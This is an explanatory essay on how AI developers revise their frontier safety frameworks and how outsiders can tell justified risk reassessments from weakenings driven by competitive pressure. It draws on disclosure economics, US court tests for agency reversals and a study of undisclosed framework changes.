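# Weakened AI safety commitments and justified risk reassessments: how to tell them apart

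## What is an AI safety framework, and what counts as weakening one?

An AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Companies deal with much smaller harms, such as a chatbot insulting a customer, under other rules.

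Developers revise their frameworks often. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counted nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of xAI's and four of Google DeepMind's. Some revisions leave a company promising less than before. The company may have learned that the old promise guarded against the wrong thing, or it may have found the promise burdensome while rivals were catching up. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these two cases apart.

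### One commitment, step by step

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will wait if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" condition, or tripwire, is met when a model can stand in for an expert adviser well enough to give someone without deep training a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic biological or chemical weapon.

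The "then" part sets two requirements. The developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice. It must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do this should not release or keep the model until it can. The promise requires little beyond testing from a developer whose models are nowhere near the tripwire. That is much of its appeal, since people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

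OpenAI's 2025 framework has the same structure, with more parts. It begins with the three kinds of risk OpenAI tests for, which it calls tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. The choice of categories matters because a danger that is off the list triggers nothing under the framework, however capable the model. Companies choose different categories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows Meta covering only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks at that time, while Google DeepMind also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions).

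OpenAI then sets capability thresholds for each category, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices (anyone with basic technical training in the field) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It reaches the higher "Critical" threshold when it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat with no human involved.

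Nobody can measure this directly, since the ideal experiment would have novices build and release real weapons. Developers use stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory work. OpenAI starts with automated tests that have pass marks set beforehand, can follow them with slower work such as laboratory studies, and ends with what it calls holistic judgment on all the evidence. The stand-ins are usually easier than the real task, as Karnofsky points out, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes might be.

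When a model reaches High, OpenAI requires protection against theft and, before any outside release, measures against misuse. These measures might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, or limiting access to people it has vetted. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

Finally, a framework sets out who decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse it. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the executives responsible for OpenAI's commercial success also approve any loosening of its rules.

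Other frameworks have fewer of these parts. Of the twelve that METR compared, all described safeguards for released models, nine had capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that most of them reserved phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the biggest steps, including pausing development, so many commitments were loose before anyone revised them.

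### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic credits the idea of a safety framework to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR, and describes itself as the first major AI company to act on it. In the first version of its policy, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) made what it called a public commitment that would "evolve over time". The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes as perhaps the most notable element a commitment to pause training or delay release whenever the company's ability to build models outran its ability to meet its own safety procedures. Anthropic stressed that it was making these commitments unilaterally.

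OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a version marked "Beta" (OpenAI, 2023). The beta tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy. It graded each from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model to users only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, and could develop a model further only if it scored high or below. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative and expected to refine them. A team that wanted to change the framework had to make a case to the Safety Advisory Group and summarize the evidence for and against the change.

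In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the companies described as voluntary. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents. Six had published nothing comparable, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

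No law required the companies to write these early frameworks, although the European Union and California have since attached legal duties to them. The signatories at Seoul said that their approaches might change as the science did, and agreed to tell the public about any changes and give their reasons. So a revision alone is not evidence of bad faith.

### How a commitment changes

Deciding whether a revision weakened a framework requires a rule for comparing the two versions. The most explicit one available is Zhu's codebook, written for a study of how much developers disclose about their own revisions. Zhu compares commitments, which are statements of any strength that bind a company to a practice. Descriptions of risks and reports of past tests do not count. Zhu follows each commitment from one version to the next and checks it for material changes, meaning changes in at least one of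 six dimensions: scope, threshold or trigger, actor, strength of obligation, disclosure, and consequence.

The sentences in the table below are invented, and no company wrote them.

| What changes | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: a category goes | We will test each model for help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and fraud. | We will test each model for help with cyberattacks and bioweapons. |
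| Scope: a safeguard narrows | We will protect model weights against theft by outsiders and by staff. | We will protect model weights against theft by outsiders. |
| Threshold: higher | We will add safeguards once a model doubles novices' success in the laboratory. | We will add safeguards once a model triples novices' success in the laboratory. |
| Threshold: vaguer | We will add safeguards once a model doubles novices' success in the laboratory. | We will add safeguards once a model substantially helps novices in the laboratory. |
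| Actor | We will pay an outside laboratory to check our results. | We will check our results in-house. |
| Strength of obligation | We will retest each model every six months. | We may retest each model every six months. |
| Disclosure | We will publish our full test results. | We will publish a summary of our test results. |
| Consequence | If safeguards are not ready, we will stop training. | If safeguards are not ready, we will speed up work on them. |

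Zhu ranks strength of obligation on four levels. The strongest includes "must", "will" and "commit to", along with plain statements of practice such as "we test every model", which work as standing promises in a policy document. The second level includes "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third includes "may", "could" and "consider", and the weakest includes "recommend" and "encourage". The retesting promise in the table drops two levels because one word changed.

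Two outcomes fall slightly outside the six dimensions. A company can remove a commitment altogether, or it can move one to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Suppose a developer moves its promise of a yearly outside audit from the framework to a separate security policy. The audits may continue exactly as before, but readers who check the framework will no longer find the promise, and the company can now edit it in a place where fewer people look.

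Some of Zhu's rules are conventions that another coder might have set differently. Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as defining what a commitment covers, so dropping an item is material, while a list that begins with "for example" is only illustrative. This distinction comes from legal interpretation, and a company's policy staff may not have had it in mind when drafting. When a commitment becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu records it as weakened and flags it as mixed, which pushes doubtful cases toward the unfavourable label. Replacing a numerical threshold with a vague one is also hard to classify, because a cautious person could decide that "substantially helps" has been met before "doubles" has. Treating the loss of a number as a weakening is still reasonable, because an outsider who could once have checked whether a model had crossed the threshold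 now has to take the company's word for it.

A weakening is a material change that makes a commitment narrower, less binding or harder to trigger, with outright removal as the extreme case. Zhu rejected simpler methods of identifying such changes. Counting every edit would treat typing corrections the same as changes to duties. Looking only at words like "will" and "may" would miss changes of scope, actor and consequence, which made up most of the material changes in the frameworks Zhu compared.

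### Direction and motive

All of this concerns whether a promise became stronger or weaker, not why, and Zhu expressly declines to infer intent from the coding.

In the earlier invented example, a developer sets its threshold at the point where a model doubles novices' success in the laboratory. Suppose later trials show that the gain came entirely from easy steps, and that novices still fail at the step that defeats most would-be weapon makers. If the developer then raises its threshold, the change is a weakening under the codebook, but it is also the right decision, because the old threshold would have imposed costly safeguards on models that did not pose the risk. Early thresholds were bound to need corrections like this, since OpenAI itself regarded its first ones as speculative. Tests can err in either direction. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky notes that a model may pass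 a test because it memorised similar tasks in training, or fail one because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools. A developer that learns honestly from the evidence should therefore tighten some thresholds and loosen others, although one that began with a deliberate safety margin would expect to loosen more often.

A firmly worded commitment doesn't guarantee careful conduct, because a company can promise to stop training and then not stop. Stelling and colleagues list this among the limits of their scores, which measure what companies have written down and may not match what they do.

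A company can also change its framework's wording without changing its practice. On its lawyers' advice, it might delete a promise to retest every six months and still retest every month. Practice that weakens while the wording stays the same is harder to detect. Where a framework leaves the crucial decision to holistic judgment, as OpenAI's does, the people deciding can become more lenient without any change to the text, so comparing versions would not reveal it.

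The wording still matters because outsiders have little else to go on. If a company deletes a commitment, an employee who objects to a release or a journalist asking why one went ahead can no longer hold the company to it, even if the company had a good reason for the deletion.

A weakening has to meet two conditions to count as a justified reassessment. The change must follow from new information about the risk or the safeguard, and the company must have been willing to make it even with nothing to gain commercially. The first condition can be checked at least partly against the record, but the second concerns what the company would have done in different circumstances. A change can meet the first and fail the second, since a company may have sound new evidence and also welcome it as an excuse.

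## How could an observer tell new evidence from competitive pressure?

A company that relaxes a safety commitment usually has one or more of four reasons. The hazard may have proved smaller than the company feared, as with the novices who still fail at the hardest laboratory step. The safeguard or test may have proved useless or badly calibrated. For example, a misuse filter might block students but not determined attackers, or a test might flag harmless models along with dangerous ones. Rivals may have made restraint pointless, because anyone the company's model refuses can use theirs instead. Or the commitment may take too much money or staff time, or delay releases too long.

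Evidence that a hazard is smaller than expected or that a safeguard doesn't work can support a justified reassessment. A rival's conduct affects what one company's restraint can achieve, but people disagree about whether that is a good enough reason to weaken a commitment. A company will want to weaken an expensive commitment whatever the risk turns out to be.

### One edit, several reasons

An edit to a safety commitment rarely shows why the company made it. In its February 2025 framework, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, committed to having outside red teams (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues compared that version with the August one and noted that the commitment was gone. xAI may have decided that its models were less dangerous than it had assumed, or the outside testers may have found nothing that its own staff had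 missed. It may also have noticed that some competitors promised less, or the testing may have threatened to delay releases. The edit fits all four reasons equally well, and according to Zhu, xAI published no explanation for the revision. The edit may also be harmless, since Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify its public documents while strengthening what it does internally.

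Different reasons for weakening a commitment should leave different evidence. If a hazard has proved smaller than expected, it is smaller for everyone, so independent researchers should be able to reach the same view. If a safeguard failed but the danger remains, the company would naturally adopt a better safeguard, so removing the old one without a replacement needs explaining. If the company relaxed a rule because of a rival, it should be able to name what the rival did, and it should restore the rule if the rival stops. If it relaxed the rule because of cost, it should restore the rule if the cost falls.

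A single decision can also have several reasons. A well-documented example is the car safety rule at issue in the US Supreme Court case *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. In February 1981 a new Secretary of Transportation reopened the rule, citing changed economic circumstances and the car industry's difficulties. Later that year the department's road safety agency cancelled it for a different stated reason. In 1977 the agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly belts that owners could detach permanently. The agency said it could no longer predict much gain in safety, and that about $1 billion was too much to spend without one.

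A safeguard that no longer worked, the behaviour of other companies and the cost all contributed to the agency's decision to cancel the rule, though nobody claimed that crashes had become less dangerous. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, added that the agency's new view "seems to be related to the election of a new President". With so many factors involved, an observer would learn more by asking whether the agency would have cancelled the rule if the car industry had been prospering than by looking for a single real reason.

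### Weighing the clues

The answer has to come from clues. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how much each clue should count. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a clue under one explanation divided by the probability of seeing it under the other. A clue that is equally likely under both has a ratio of 1 and gives no reason to favor either one, however suspicious it looks.

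The example below compares two explanations for a weakened commitment. "Evidence" means that the change was a justified reassessment. "Pressure" covers changes made because of rivals or cost, including mixed cases in which the company had real evidence but would not have acted on it without something to gain. The numbers are all invented, because real ones would require knowing the companies' motives, which is what an observer is trying to work out.

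| What the company publishes | Out of 100 weakenings caused by pressure | Out of 100 weakenings caused by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No reason and no evidence | 60 | 30 |
| A reason but no evidence | 30 | 30 |
| A reason and the evidence | 10 | 40 |

Suppose a developer raises a capability threshold two weeks before releasing a model, without giving a reason or evidence. The observer starts at even odds. The rationale is missing in 60 of the pressure cases and 30 of the evidence cases, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that 40 of the pressure cases and 20 of the evidence cases fall in the month before a release, and that timing is unrelated to what the company publishes. The ratio for timing is then also 2. The odds become 1 × 2 × 2, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% probability that pressure caused the change.

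In the table, every company that gives no reason also publishes no evidence, so an observer who already knows that the reason is missing learns nothing more from the missing evidence. The ratio for the two together is 60 to 30, or 2, the same as for the missing reason alone. Missing evidence has a ratio of 1.5 by itself, because 90 of the pressure cases and 60 of the evidence cases lack published evidence, but counting it as a third clue would wrongly raise the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%.

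The ratios for two clues can be multiplied only when, under each explanation, seeing one clue doesn't make the other more likely. Silence and timing could fail this condition too. Staff rushing to finish a release have less time to explain a change, whatever the motive for it, and the combined ratio for silence and timing would then be below 4. Press coverage makes the problem worse, because five articles that point to the same release date count as one clue.

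The answer also depends heavily on where the observer starts.

| Belief in pressure before the clues | After the clues | If the missing evidence is wrongly counted too |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 86% |
| 80% | 94% | 96% |

Two people can agree about every clue and still end up 31% and 94% confident that competitive pressure drove the change, because they began with different views of the company. The clues raise both people's odds by the same factor. Their starting beliefs should rest on other evidence, such as how the company's earlier changes looked in hindsight or how closely rivals were pressing it at the time. An observer who is suspicious of a company because it never explains itself, and who then treats the missing explanation as a new clue, counts the same evidence twice.

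In the same table, published evidence appears in 10 of the pressure cases and 40 of the evidence cases, so seeing it lowers an observer's estimate that pressure caused the change from 50% to 20%. If the change also came just before a release, the estimate is 33%. On these numbers, publication shifts the estimate more than silence does, because companies without good evidence have little to publish and many companies with good evidence never publish it.

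The ratios need as much justification as the starting belief. If a company releases a model every month, every revision falls within a month of the next release, so the timing ratio is 1 and the odds in the example drop from 4:1 to 2:1.

### Should revisions go both ways?

The direction of a series of revisions offers a further clue. People who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule cannot expect new evidence to make them less worried on average. If they did expect that, they should already be less worried.

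Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that models at some level of ability help novices make weapons, and plans a trial. The trial has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of an alarm is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%. An alarm would raise the developer's estimate to about 73%, and no alarm would lower it to about 14%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is 0.44 × 73% + 0.56 × 14%, or about 40%, the same as the original estimate.

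A developer that expects its next few studies, on average, to justify looser rules should loosen them now. If its rules follow its beliefs about risk and keep loosening year after year, something other than new evidence about risk is probably part of the explanation.

An if-then commitment already allows for models getting better, so rapid progress means the commitment will apply sooner but gives no reason to strengthen or weaken it. The relevant evidence is about whether the ability that triggers the commitment is as dangerous as the company thought, or whether the safeguards work.

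About three quarters of the material changes that Zhu traced between successive framework versions were weakenings. Zhu does not compare this share with an even split because, Zhu argues, no theory predicts one. The argument from expected beliefs comes close to predicting one, but honest revisions could still lean one way for several reasons.

The argument concerns the average size of the changes, so an observer learns little from counting how many go each way. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a hazard at 10% and runs three tests, each of which has a 50% chance of catching the hazard if it exists and never raises a false alarm. About 91% of the time, all three tests will come back clear, and the developer's estimate will fall from 10% to 1.4%. The remaining 9% of the time, it will get an alarm and should tighten its rules sharply. Most honest developers in this position would therefore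 loosen their rules three times in a row. Counting the changes in a single document is also a poor guide, because one meeting can rewrite thirty commitments, which is closer to one decision than to thirty.

Evidence that narrows uncertainty can also justify loosening a cautious threshold. Suppose a developer's best guess is that danger begins when a model triples novices' success in the laboratory, but it might begin anywhere between 1.5 and 4.5 times. A careful developer sets the threshold at 1.5. If later research narrows the range to between 2 and 4, the same caution puts the threshold at 2, even though the best guess is still 3. Outsiders can check this explanation if the developer said at the start that it was building in a margin. The explanation is weaker if the developer first mentions the margin when it loosens the threshold.

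Observers' prior beliefs also affect how they interpret weakened commitments. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) showed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other, on average, closer to the view they themselves started with. Someone who always thought that developers exaggerated the danger would have predicted that they would loosen their rules as they learned more, while someone who thought developers too relaxed would have predicted that they would tighten them. The same series of weakened commitments will therefore seem to vindicate the first person and will worry the second, though neither is reasoning badly.

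A month's delay costs a company more once it has large revenues to lose, so the safety rule that suits it best may get looser every year while its view of the hazard stays the same. This rising cost would explain a run of weakenings without making them justified reassessments.

Finally, companies are more likely to revise some rules than others. A developer might have 100 rules, of which 20 are too strict and 20 too lax. The strict ones delay launches and irritate staff, so the company notices and corrects 15 of them. The lax ones cause no such trouble, and it corrects only 5. Three quarters of its revisions are then weakenings, and the evidence supports every one. Yet the company is left with 15 rules that are too lax and 5 that are too strict, so the framework as a whole is weaker than the evidence warrants. Commercial pressure can cause this by affecting which rules people study, even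 if it distorts none of the studies. An observer who checks weakenings one at a time will miss this, and would need to ask what the company has done to look for rules that are too lax.

### What silence suggests

When a company weakens a commitment and publishes no evidence, critics often conclude that it had none. Economists have worked out when this inference is sound. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who can disclose or withhold information about his product, and found that buyers expect whatever he withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a closely related argument the same year.

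Suppose products vary in quality from 1 to 10, and each salesman knows his product's score and can prove it at no cost. If buyers assumed that a silent salesman's product was average, at 5.5, every salesman with a 6 or better would prove his score. The silent ones would then have scores from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would prove theirs too. This continues until only the salesman with a 1 has nothing to gain from proving his score. Buyers who understand this assume that a silent salesman's product is a 1.

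For safety frameworks, the salesman is a developer and the score is the strength of its evidence for relaxing a commitment. A developer with a convincing trial gains by publishing it, because doing so avoids the suspicion that silent companies face. Silence should therefore mean that the evidence is weak, but this argument relies on conditions that often fail.

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. If a study identified the laboratory step at which most would-be weapon makers fail, publishing it in full would show them where to concentrate their effort. This is a good reason to withhold the details, but a company can usually still say that it ran a study, how many people took part, who reviewed it and roughly what it found, and it can give the full results to a government institute. Anthropic's policy, in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, included a promise of this kind for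 worrying findings about weapons. Outside review has a weakness too, because none of the twelve companies in their comparison promised to let external evaluators write their reports without interference.

Disclosure can also be costly, because lawyers have to review what a company publishes and rivals can learn from it. Suppose that proving a score costs a salesman the equivalent of a little over two points. Everyone with a 5 or less will now keep quiet, and buyers will rate silent products at 3, which is below average but far from the worst. Companies will sometimes keep good and middling evidence private for the same reason. More outside scrutiny doesn't always help. Kartik and colleagues found that when disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, each party may, under some conditions, disclose less because it expects others to disclose more.

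The audience may also doubt whether the evidence exists, a case that the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. If half of the salesmen in the example cannot know or prove their scores, those with poor scores can hide among them. Salesmen who can prove scores from 1 to 4 will stay silent, and buyers will rate a silent product at about 4.6, only a little below the average of 5.5. An outsider who doesn't know whether a developer ran a trial is in the same position as these buyers, and should treat silence as mildly bad news.

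In Dye's setting, though, a firm with nothing to report has done nothing wrong, whereas a developer that says it weakened a commitment because of new information should have that information. If it ran no trial and made no new analysis, it is not hiding bad results, but the change was not based on new evidence either. Doubt about whether evidence exists therefore protects a developer only from the suspicion that it is hiding bad results.

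Companies also fail to mention changes that would make them look good. Zhu found that developers' published accounts did not clearly identify about half of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Much of their silence must therefore come from carelessness or haste, which is why the invented table above gives a missing rationale a ratio of only 2.

### What US courts ask of an agency that reverses itself

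US courts face the same problem when a government agency drops a rule. They ask whether the agency gave an adequate explanation at the time, which they can judge without knowing its motives.

The Supreme Court set out much of the test when State Farm, an insurance company, challenged the cancellation of the car restraint rule. The Court held that an agency may change its policies, but if it rescinds a rule, it must supply a "reasoned analysis" of the change and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The Court also said that changing circumstances are no more likely to call for dropping a rule than for revising or extending it.

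The cancellation failed the test. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which the agency still believed to be effective. The agency had not considered this, and all nine justices thought that omission was enough to invalidate the cancellation. Lawyers for the carmakers offered arguments against airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars, but the Court refused to consider reasons the agency had not given. The Court added in a footnote that the agency could have suspended the rule while it studied the alternatives.

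The justices split five to four over the belts. The agency had said it was too uncertain whether automatic belts would increase belt use. Surveys of cars that already had them showed usage at least twice as high as with ordinary belts, for example 70% against 31% in one 1980 model. The agency replied that the buyers of those cars were not typical. The majority accepted that the agency was entitled to doubt the surveys, but thought it had overlooked how forgetful people are, since an automatic belt, once fastened, keeps working until someone detaches it. The majority held that an agency may cancel a rule because of serious uncertainty, but must explain the evidence it has and cannot "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'". Generally it must also explain why it is cancelling the rule without first looking for more evidence. Rehnquist and three others thought the agency's explanation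 of the belt decision was adequate, though not exemplary.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court considered what an agency must show when it changes a policy. For years the Federal Communications Commission had excused broadcasters for a single passing swear word, but in 2004 it announced that it would stop doing so. A lower court wanted the Commission to show why its original reasons no longer held and why the new rule was at least as good as the old one. The Supreme Court disagreed. It ruled that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new one, but need not convince a court that they are better than the old reasons. The agency must explain itself in more detail when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict earlier ones, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy.

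The Court also limited the evidence that a judge can demand. The Commission did not need a controlled study that exposed some children to swearing on television and shielded others from all of it, because nobody could run one. The limit does not hold when an agency could readily have obtained the data. This distinction applies well to AI, where a developer can run laboratory trials with harmless substitutes and report the results of tests it has already run.

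In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a unanimous decision about flavoured e-cigarettes, the Supreme Court returned to the test and reduced it to two questions: whether the agency changed its policy, and whether it showed awareness of the change and offered good reasons. The agency had also told manufacturers that their marketing plans would be critical to their applications, then openly chose not to evaluate the plans "for the sake of efficiency". It did not contest this, but argued that the error made no difference to the result. The Court sent that question back to the lower court.

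Pierce (2026) argues in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that the Court could easily weaken this test, because the statute that governs agencies contains little to support such a strong duty. He notes that in 1935 the Court upheld a rule merely because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible theory for it. Pierce hopes the Court will keep the stronger version, which he thinks stops policy from swinging back and forth with each new president. An outsider who excuses a developer's revision because they can imagine a good reason for it is applying the 1935 standard.

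Nobody can take an AI company to court under this test for revising a voluntary policy, but readers can use the test to judge the company's explanation. The test needs one adjustment for companies. Rehnquist thought it perfectly reasonable for a new administration to weigh costs and benefits differently, because voters had chosen it, but the people who would bear the risk of a company's new strategy haven't voted for it.

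The test also doesn't reveal the motive for a change. In the swearing case, Justice Scalia acknowledged, in a passage that only four of the nine justices endorsed, that political pressure from Congress had spurred the change. The Court upheld the new policy anyway because the reasons for it were good enough. A developer's rationale can likewise pass the test even if pressure caused the change. A good rationale means the change wasn't baseless and should lower an observer's suspicion, but it doesn't establish that the company would have acted without the pressure.

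Turned into questions for a developer's rationale, the test looks like this:

- Does the company say plainly which commitment it changed, and that the new one is weaker?
- Which of the four reasons does it give: the hazard, the safeguard, rivals or cost?
- If the old commitment rested on a factual claim, what has the company learned that contradicts it?
- Has it published the evidence it relied on, or explained why it can't and who else has seen it?
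- If better evidence was readily available, why did the company change the commitment before getting it?
- Does the reason justify the whole change, or would a narrower commitment, a replacement safeguard or a temporary suspension have been enough?
- Who relied on the old commitment, and what does the company say to them?
- Did the company give its reasons when it made the change, or only after criticism?
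- Does it answer the best objections that outsiders have raised? Courts require this of agencies, as Pierce notes, for every well-supported criticism of a proposed rule.

The developer that raises its threshold from a doubling of novices' success to a tripling might announce, "We have updated our biology threshold to reflect our latest understanding of the risk." Readers would learn that the threshold changed, but they couldn't answer any of the other questions.

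Or it might say that the old threshold assumed any improvement would bring novices closer to a weapon, but that in this spring's trial all the improvement came from easy steps and nobody completed the hardest one. It might add that it considered keeping the old threshold alongside a separate test of the hardest step but found no reliable test, and that a government institute has the full results. Readers could check most of this or ask the institute about it. A critic might reply that the lack of a reliable test is a reason to keep the old threshold until one exists. The Supreme Court raised a similar objection to the road safety agency when it asked why the agency had cancelled the rule before looking for more evidence.

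## How much do developers reveal when they revise their frameworks?

Outsiders can question a change to a safety framework only if they know the company made it. Comparing two long policy documents sentence by sentence is slow, so most readers rely on the company's account of the revision. That account may be a changelog (a list of changes, usually at the back of the document), a blog post, or a redline (a copy of the text with every deletion and insertion marked). In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu measured how much a reader can learn from these accounts.

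### Measuring what an account leaves out

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after the Seoul summit. The collection has 43 framework files and nine companion documents. Nine of the 43 files replaced an earlier file under the same version label, so two people could have different documents with the same label. Most of the replacements fixed typos or links, but two of the edits in Meta's March 2025 replacement changed commitments.

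Seven of the developers had issued at least two labelled versions, for a total of 19 revisions. Anthropic published redlines for five of them. Companies explained six others with itemised changelogs and four with prose, usually an announcement post. xAI made the remaining four and explained none of them.

Zhu compared 12 of the 19 pairs of versions in detail, leaving out the redlined pairs because a redline shows every edit. This gave 710 commitments to classify, including those that appeared only in a newer version.

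A material change counts as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without making the direction clear. It is silent if the account mentions neither.

Microsoft only partly announced one of its changes. Its first framework promised a discussion every six months about improving the framework, and its 2026 version promised one at least every twelve months. The changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader learns from this that the schedule changed, but not that the discussions could now be half as frequent.

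The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the account. It has two versions, depending on how partly announced changes count:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When OpenAI replaced its beta framework in April 2025, it published a changelog with twelve numbered items. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which OpenAI announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate of undisclosed changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 57%, and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 24%. The announced changes include the competitor clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them. One change OpenAI did not mention concerns access for testing by outside researchers and governments, which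 it had promised to keep providing and which is now optional.

The lenient rate suits readers who will open both versions and only need to know where to look, while the strict rate suits those who have to rely on the changelog, as a journalist on a deadline might.

### Two thirds of changes, or three in ten

Zhu's counts for the eight revisions that came with an account are below.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
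|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
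| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Readers could identify only about a third of the changes from what the companies published. For another third they would know roughly where to look, and for the remaining 30% they would have no warning.

The totals leave out xAI because it publishes no account of its changes, so a rate can't be calculated. Zhu found 88 material changes in xAI's four revisions. Counting all of them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The totals also leave out Anthropic's redlined revisions, where the rate is zero by definition. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes, all marked in the redline.

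The rate depends partly on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a company loosens a promise to test for three dangers every six months, and writes in its changelog that it has "revised its testing provisions". A coder could count this as one partly announced change, or as three by treating each danger separately. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, and counted a section as announced if the company had clearly announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Even by this generous standard, companies had not clearly announced any change in about half of the sections they changed.

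Companies were best at reporting changes to what they test for (a strict non-reporting rate of 46%) and worst at reporting changes to governance, such as who reviews a decision (78%). Zhu did not test these differences for statistical significance, and some of the categories are small.

Longer accounts were not reliably more informative. Microsoft's was 291 words long and Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000, but readers could not identify most of the changes from either. The strict rate was 61% for itemised changelogs and 70% for prose accounts. To test this difference, Zhu listed all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as "prose". About 13% of them gave a difference at least as large, so it could easily be due to chance.

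The number of separate items in an account seemed to matter more. The more items a company listed, the lower the strict rate tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would mean the two always move in opposite directions). Zhu concludes that listing changes individually is what helps, but the evidence is thin. With only eight revisions, a correlation that strong would turn up about one time in eight even if the two were unrelated, and the correlation shrank to −0.13 when Zhu adjusted for the number of changes in each revision.

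The redlined Anthropic revision is better evidence for the value of detailed lists. Anthropic also published a short changelog and an entry in its version history, but a reader with only those documents could not have identified two of the five changes.

### Are weakenings harder to spot?

Of the 306 material changes that Zhu traced from an older version to a newer one, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out. It is 70% without the changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. The exceptions to the pattern were Meta's revision, Google DeepMind's 2026 revision and an xAI revision with only four material changes.

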